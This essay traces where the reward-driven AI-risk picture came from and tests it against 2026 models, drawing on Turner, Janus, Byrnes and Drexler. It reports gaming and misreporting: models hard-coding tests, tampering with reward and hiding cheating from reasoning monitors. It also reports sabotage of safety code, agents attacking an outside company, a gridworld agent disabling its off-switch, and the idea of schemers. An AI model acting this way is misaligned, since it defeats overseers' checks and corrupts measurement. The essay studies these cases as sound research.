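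Yudkowsky made the evolutionary argument in essays in 2007, before the labs existed. The labs contributed the maze-running agent, which turned an analogy into something researchers could build and test. They also made it normal to think of an AI as a neural policy that training had found and that nobody could read. This part of the picture doesn't depend on games, since a network trained on text could also acquire a goal that its designers had not chosen.

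Richard Ngo borrowed more directly in *Multi-agent safety*, which he wrote in 2020 while working at DeepMind. It drew on the theory of autocurricula that Leibo's group had published the year before. Ngo argued that if AGI arose among agents that set each other's challenges, its designers would have less control over its goals than the usual picture assumed. A reward for surviving or winning would not specify what the agents came to want, because much of that would depend on how they had to treat each other. He therefore looked at ways to shape the environment so that the agents would learn to follow instructions as they developed.

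Probably no one could have written this in 2008. Older writers had discussed societies of machines, but Ngo's argument needs self-play that works and a theory of why it might continue. But he didn't treat self-play as the only route to AGI. *AGI safety from first principles*, which he published a few months later, also discusses GPT-3 and the possibility that a system trained on one kind of data would generalise to tasks it had never practised.

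### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the picture of AGI as a single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from how companies develop AI. They build each system to provide a particular service, such as translating text or designing a chip, and give it limited time and resources. As AI improves, it can take over more of the work of building such systems. Eventually, the collection of services could do anything a person can and quickly develop a new service for any new task, although no single part of it would have broad aims of its own.

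In this model, an AI that improves AI does not have to improve itself. One service might propose network designs, another might test them, and people could decide what to build with the results. This would allow progress as fast as Yudkowsky feared without a single system taking over. Drexler also argued that a reward is a training signal, and that a system trained on reward need not seek it afterwards. He could therefore form a different picture of AGI than Christiano did from the same reinforcement learning research.

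Drexler and Gwern disagreed mainly about economics. Gwern read Drexler as claiming that narrow tools would win commercially despite the advantages of agents. Drexler's services should do well if most valuable work splits into separate tasks that people can check. Agents have the advantage if that work requires long chains of decisions where each depends on the last, because checking every step costs too much.

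Drexler accepted that agents could be dangerous. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement of his that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". People could build an agent out of services, and some probably would. His dissent shows that people could study the labs' results without adopting the single-agent picture.

### What was old and what was new

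The dates separate the parts of the picture fairly well.

| Part of the picture | Earlier theory | What the labs could add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and resource seeking | Omohundro, 2008 | Small demonstrations, such as a gridworld agent that disabled its off-switch |
| Reward as the agent's goal | Hutter, 2000 | Working agents, some of which exploited a faulty score |
| A goal that differs from the trainer's | Yudkowsky on evolution, 2007 | Neural policies, and mazes in which to test them |
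| Sudden jumps in ability | Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, from 2008 | A measured example in one game |
| Good behaviour in tests, bad behaviour later | Bostrom, 2014 | Simulated training worlds that differ from the real one |
| Agents that train each other | Loose analogies with evolution | Self-play at scale and a theory of autocurricula |

Nearly all the reasons for expecting a catastrophe came from older theory. Someone who had never heard of DeepMind could have held them, and several people did. The labs mainly changed the risk writers' ideas about how AGI would be trained and how soon it might come. The labs also gave the writers agents to experiment on, which may have had the largest effect, because researchers tend to think in terms of the systems they work with.

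The strongest evidence that this habit lasted comes from November 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3. In a conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He placed it at the frontier of "the most AGI-ish part" of modern AI. By then language models could write essays and translate, but a system that learned quickly from reward still looked more like AGI to him. He may have picked up that view from the labs' work on Atari, or he may have chosen the system that best matched a theory he already held.

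### Evidence that could decide it

Dated citations would help with cases like this. A researcher could compare what each writer published before and after DeepMind's first Atari results in December 2013, and before and after AlphaGo's match in March 2016. They would record whether each text presents AGI as a single agent, whether that AGI learns from reward, and what evidence the writer gives. If the picture came from the labs, agents that learn from reward should become much more common after those dates, especially among writers who cite the labs. If it came from older theory, writers should describe AGI the same way but with new examples.

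The researcher would have to use archived copies. Gwern's *'AI safety' tag*, a reading list, dates the essay on tools and agents to 2016, but the essay's current text discusses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Counting the citations in today's version would show what Gwern later found relevant, not what persuaded him in 2016.

Citations are also weak evidence of influence, because writers often choose examples to convince their readers. AlphaGo was famous in 2016 and AIXI was not, so an author whose picture of AGI came entirely from Hutter might still have written about Go. Writers' own accounts could correct for this, especially letters, drafts and forecasts from the time. Memories recorded after the success of language models are less reliable, since people now know which expectations look foolish. The most useful evidence would be probabilities or bets that writers placed on several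 designs before AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and revised soon afterwards. Christiano's "more than 10%" is the right kind of figure, but he published it only after the match.

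## Whether that picture fits the AI systems of 2026

Most of the risk writers' picture predates the systems people now apply it to. In it, an AI learns from reward and then pursues a goal with great skill. A leading model of 2026 learns to predict text, goes through reinforcement learning (RL), and then carries out tasks for users as an agent. Critics of the old picture stress the text prediction, and its defenders stress the RL.

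### A predictor that can play many characters

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer Janus published *Simulators*, an essay about the nature of networks trained only to predict text. Janus saw three reasons why people who worried about AI had concentrated on agents: theory suggested that agents would be dangerous; companies would find them useful; and RL, which produces agents, had looked like the road to AGI in the 2010s. Janus still found the theory compelling but thought that GPT-3 had weakened the other two reasons. GPT-3, the most impressive new system, wrote fluent prose, which RL had never come close to doing, and nobody had trained it to pursue a goal.

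Risk writers also had names for AI systems that are not free-roaming agents. An oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out commands. According to *Janus' Simulators*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers spent the 2010s arguing over which design would be safest, and Janus argued that GPT was none of them. Given a question, the GPT of early 2022 might answer it or add five more, because a list of questions is also plausible text.

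Janus called the network a simulator and its characters simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern the motion of rocks and people but don't share any person's goals. A text predictor can continue a story about a smuggler who plans a route across four borders, and then a story in which the police catch him. The smuggler has a goal, but the network would just as readily produce his opponent. Nobody needed this distinction for an Atari agent, because the trained policy and the agent are the same thing.

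The two kinds of training also pull in different directions. Suppose that in the training text a certain question is followed by "yes" 70% of the time and by "no" 30% of the time. A text predictor's error is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "yes" 70%, its average error is

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits

If the network gives "yes" a probability of 99%, its average loss rises to 2.0 bits. But an agent that earns a point for every correct guess should say "yes" every time. Training on prediction therefore teaches a network to reproduce the whole range of what people write, including mistakes, while training on reward pushes it towards whichever answer scores best.

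Janus also gave a reason why a pure predictor should not seek power. In pretraining the text is fixed and the network's guesses don't affect what it sees next, so it never gets the chance to learn that one output leads to easier predictions later. An agent that cared about predicting well, by contrast, might steer a conversation towards easy text or resist being switched off.

Janus accepted that the characters can plan, persuade and do harm, so the essay did not promise safety. Its argument about power holds only as long as nobody scores the network's own output and trains it on the result, which is what RL does. The essay describes the first stage of a 2026 model's training well, but leaves open how much of what that stage produces survives the next.

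### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of RL, criticised a different part of the picture. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he accepted that agents learn from reward but denied that they will come to care about reward above all else. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

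His argument rests on how policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change a network. In the simplest version, after each action:

change in the weights = η · R · (the direction that makes this action more likely)

R is the reward and η, the learning rate, sets the general size of the steps. Take a model that has to make a faulty program pass its tests. It can repair the fault, or it can "hard-code" the answers, which means writing the expected outputs straight into the program. Let a single weight θ control the choice, so that the chance of hard-coding is

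p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

For this policy, the direction in the formula is 1 − p after hard-coding and −p after a repair. The table starts from p = 10%. It uses η = 1, a far larger step than a lab would take, to make the effect visible.

| What the model did | Reward | Change in θ | New chance of hard-coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded the answers | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Hard-coded the answers | 1 | +0.9 | 21% |
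| Hard-coded the answers | 2 | +1.8 | 40% |
| Repaired the fault | 1 | −0.1 | 9% |

In the formula, reward only multiplies how strongly training reinforces what the model has just done, so doubling the reward doubles the size of the step. The formula does not require the network to have any representation of the reward. (PPO uses the advantage in place of R, so an action is reinforced only if it turns out better than expected.) Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something that anyone would want.

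He illustrated this with a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later finds out that a button delivers the reward, pressing it would put no rubbish in the bin and would retrain the robot to press buttons. A robot that has learned to care about rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, even though they know how pleasant the drugs would be.

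Turner also answered the argument that training selects for agents with high reward and must therefore produce agents that want reward. Like Hubinger and his colleagues, he pointed out that evolution had not produced people who mainly want to spread their genes. Training selects just as strongly for agents that want something that reliably accompanies reward, such as the green arrow in Hubinger's maze.

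None of this prevents cheating. Suppose that repairs pass the tests half the time and hard-coded answers always pass. From p = 10%, the average change in θ is

0.1 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.045

Hard-coding therefore becomes more common, whatever the model's motive. If the checkers detect hard-coded answers and give them no reward, the average becomes −0.045 and hard-coding becomes less common. An agent can go round in circles like the boat in CoastRunners without being interested in the score itself.

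Turner limited his claim to methods like PPO, and it is weaker for systems that search. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead through possible games, and the more such a program searches, the more its choice depends on the true result of the game rather than on habits from training. Such programs will give up territory to make a narrow win safer, because they are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin. Turner agreed that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would seize control of its reward, but doubted that real training leads to anything like AIXI. However, a simple update rule can also produce a network that does its own searching. DeepMind's AdA, for example, learned through RL to experiment during a task until it found what earned reward.

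People are an awkward example for both sides because they don't live for reward alone but aren't indifferent to it either. In the forum discussion of Turner's later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), a reader pointed to obesity. Food companies learned to make food that sets off the brain's reward system more strongly than anything our ancestors ate, and many people eat too much of it.

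### What the older arguments assumed

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner applied this reasoning to the field's founding texts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had assumed that RL agents maximise reward, and expected them to take control of the reward signal as they became more intelligent. He thought this failure, known as wireheading, made RL look unpromising. Turner called this nonsense. He pointed out that RL from human feedback had since become one of the best tools for making language models behave well, the opposite of what Bostrom's argument would suggest. He added that he had spent thousands of hours researching theorems inspired by the same mistake.

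Turner was right about the forecast but less fair about the theory. Bostrom's example was a backgammon program, which estimates future reward and picks the move it rates best, much as DQN does. The update formula above describes a different kind of algorithm, so it can't show that Bostrom was wrong about the kind he discussed.

Turner also rejected a "counting argument" that training will probably produce a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, there are more possible schemers than honest systems, because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. Turner replied that, by the same logic, networks would never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Nearly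 all the functions that fit those 992 sums get the others wrong, yet the network learned to compute sums it had not seen, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit.

As Turner himself said, this removes one argument for expecting schemers but is not evidence that there will be none. His essay also did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. A reader replied by asking about such a case, in which developers train a capable model for a very long time on the results of its actions, in rich environments, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. This exception has since become important because labs now train language models on the results of long tasks in software, which is much closer to the reader's case than to the light RL Turner had in mind.

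### Byrnes and the AI that comes next

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, defends the old picture without claiming that it describes recent language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he wrote that these models generally seem nice and that he found it implausible that their niceness concealed scheming. He expects another kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, to overtake them. It would learn a model of the world and use it to plan, and RL would determine which plans appeal to it. The existing system most like it is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned.

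Byrnes distinguishes language models from brain-like AGI by why they do something skilful. A language model produces a clever step mainly because a person in a similar situation would write it, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan it favours because of past and present reward.

Byrnes considers the first process, pretraining, very strange. When a network sees that the next letter is "a", training directly makes it more likely to write "a" itself. People don't automatically copy what they observe. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Most people also want to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An agent trained by reward would have no such drives unless its designers wrote them into the reward function, and Byrnes, who researches this problem, says nobody knows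 how to do that. Language models acquire human habits and norms as a by-product of imitation. He expects an agent trained without imitation to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

Byrnes also expects old specification failures to return, because designers would have to write the reward as computer code, which runs without common sense. He has since restated the conclusion more strongly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he argues that a superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its aims. An imaginary optimist in the piece objects that neither people nor language models behave this way.

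The argument is coherent, but it applies the picture to systems that don't exist, so present models can hardly count against it. It also depends on the premise that language models will fall short. A summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* reports that Byrnes still sees large gaps in how well these models plan and carry out long projects alone. Every improvement in that ability weakens the premise, since a lab whose language models can run such projects has less reason to look for a replacement.

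### Reinforcement learning on top of imitation

Another defence of the picture needs no new kind of AI. As labs add more RL to language models, human text may influence the models less and the old worries may return. Byrnes holds this view as well.

He describes training in stages. Pretraining produces a mixture of friendly, grumpy and incoherent behaviour. RL from human feedback then selects the behaviour people like, which removes most of the grumpiness. It can't distinguish real niceness from niceness that would end at the first good opportunity to cheat, because both look the same to raters. But human-written text contains much more of the real kind, so the result is mostly good.

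RL on verifiable rewards comes next, where a program checks the result. This selects for success by whatever means. Byrnes imagines a tradeoff in which labs make models more competent but lose some honesty. He thinks they can lose less honesty for each gain in competence by fixing faulty environments and supervising more closely, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely.

How much RL contributes depends on how one measures it. Byrnes made up some figures for the chance that a model proves a difficult theorem:

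| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RL from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After RL on verifiable rewards | 30% |

If each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the two kinds of RL together supply about 8. Pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the total, and Byrnes uses the example to argue that today's models mainly imitate. But a user would have noticed little improvement from pretraining alone, because the model still failed 999 times in 1,000. RL then raised its success rate to almost a third. People who call these systems imitators and people who call them products of reward can both cite these figures.

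Byrnes was more cautious about the balance in future models, warning that his description might stop being true if labs scale up RL far enough. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discussed the same question after its host found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly. Byrnes and the host discussed RL after pretraining as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, the habit of choosing actions for their results.

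### Cheating in the models of 2025 and 2026

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for two things that Turner thinks people should keep apart. One is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner argues that recent models often game specifications but almost never pursue the reward signal itself.

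Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating and then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But RL can make rare actions common. At the same rate, a training run of a million attempts would contain about 240 cases of tampering, and if tampering brought a high reward, the update would reinforce each of them. The low figure shows that the model had little inclination to tamper, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if training on that task had continued.

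Specification gaming is well documented. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had manipulated the scoring of some programming tasks. When METR's researchers asked the model afterwards whether its approach had respected the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. This bears on the objection that game-playing agents cheated only because they didn't know what people wanted. o3 could recognize, when asked, that its approach went against the user's intentions, but its answers don't prove that it considered those intentions while doing the tasks.

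In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, who had led OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, and his colleagues observed a model learning to cheat during RL on programming tasks. It ended programs early with a signal that meant success, so that the tests never ran, and it often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model continued to cheat but wrote less about it. The Atari agents produced no written reasoning, and this study suggests that labs could lose this record of a model's thinking by penalising what they read in it.

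Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is harder to place on either side. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat and then trained it by RL on programming tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, but the prompt changed the meaning of the act, which a model can understand only because it has read human text. That fits Janus's idea of a network that takes on characters better than it fits an agent shaped by reward alone, although reward started the process.

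In 2026 cheating by AI models became a problem for measuring their abilities. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR found that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model tries 100 tasks that take a person eight hours, and that it solves 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure, so the choice determines whether its time horizon is above or below eight hours.

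| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | 60 of 100 | More than eight hours |
| Left out | 40 of 80 | Eight hours |
| Counts as failure | 40 of 100 | Less than eight hours |

The incident closest to the old picture came that summer, when AI agents attacked an outside company during a test. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Bostrom had worried about agents that leave their task and go after the source of their score. But the incident is not clear evidence that these agents valued the score for its own sake, since an agent may study a scorer to find out what the task requires.

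Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't settle this. Turner lists several reasons a model might write that an action will bring more reward. It may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeat what it has read about how AI systems think, want the reward as a means to something else, or want it for its own sake. Only the last would contradict his claim.

### Which parts fit

| Part of the picture | AI systems of 2026 | Does it fit? |
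|---|---|---|
| Reward trains the system | Labs use RL after pretraining on text | Yes, as a later stage |
| It acts over long tasks | Agents write, run and correct software over many steps | Yes |
| It games its score | Researchers have caught several models doing so | Yes |
| It wants reward for its own sake | Tampering is rare and motives are hard to read | Unsettled |
| It has one fixed goal | Users set a new goal with each request | Mostly not |
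| It starts without language or any knowledge of human wishes | It has learned about both from text before RL begins | No |
| It learns mainly in simulated worlds | It learns mainly from text, then practises in software environments | No |

The picture's accurate parts describe how a system behaves once RL has begun, and its errors are mostly about where the system's knowledge comes from. The errors matter in practice because a developer can tell a language model what a task is for, which was impossible with DQN, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that explaining this can change what the model learns from the same reward.

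Prior knowledge can also make the old picture more accurate. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. He withdrew this argument in 2025 because a language model has read about reward before RL starts and may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward and may act it out. He still predicts that ordinary RL alone will not produce a reward optimizer.

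### Observations that would count

Turner has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a model that, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks, chooses a higher reward over completing its task when it can't have both. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them, without having been trained or told to maximise reward. Further examples of hard-coded tests would not count, no matter how many were found.

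Janus's description in *Simulators* holds if the characters remain interchangeable after heavy RL, so that a model trained for months to win still takes up the opposite aim when the prompt changes. It fails if the same aim appears under unrelated prompts, or if the model starts to steer users towards requests on which it can easily score well.

Testing Byrnes's claim that RL on verifiable rewards makes models less honest would require comparing models that share the same pretraining and differ only in how much RL they received. Researchers would first have to remove known loopholes from the environments, then look for lying and cheating on unrelated tasks. If lying and cheating still increase with the amount of RL, Byrnes is right that RL reduces honesty as it increases competence. If they stay level while competence grows, the problem lies in badly made environments, which labs can repair.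 His forecast of brain-like AGI would gain support if a general agent became highly capable with no human text in its training, and would lose support if language models took over long research projects without any such change of method.

Turner's criteria also include a test of where reward-seeking comes from, if it appears. Researchers could repeat the training on a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about RL, reward hacking or misbehaving AI. If that model also sought reward, RL would be enough to produce the behaviour. If it didn't, the first model had probably learned the behaviour from what people have written about AI, including writing about its risks.
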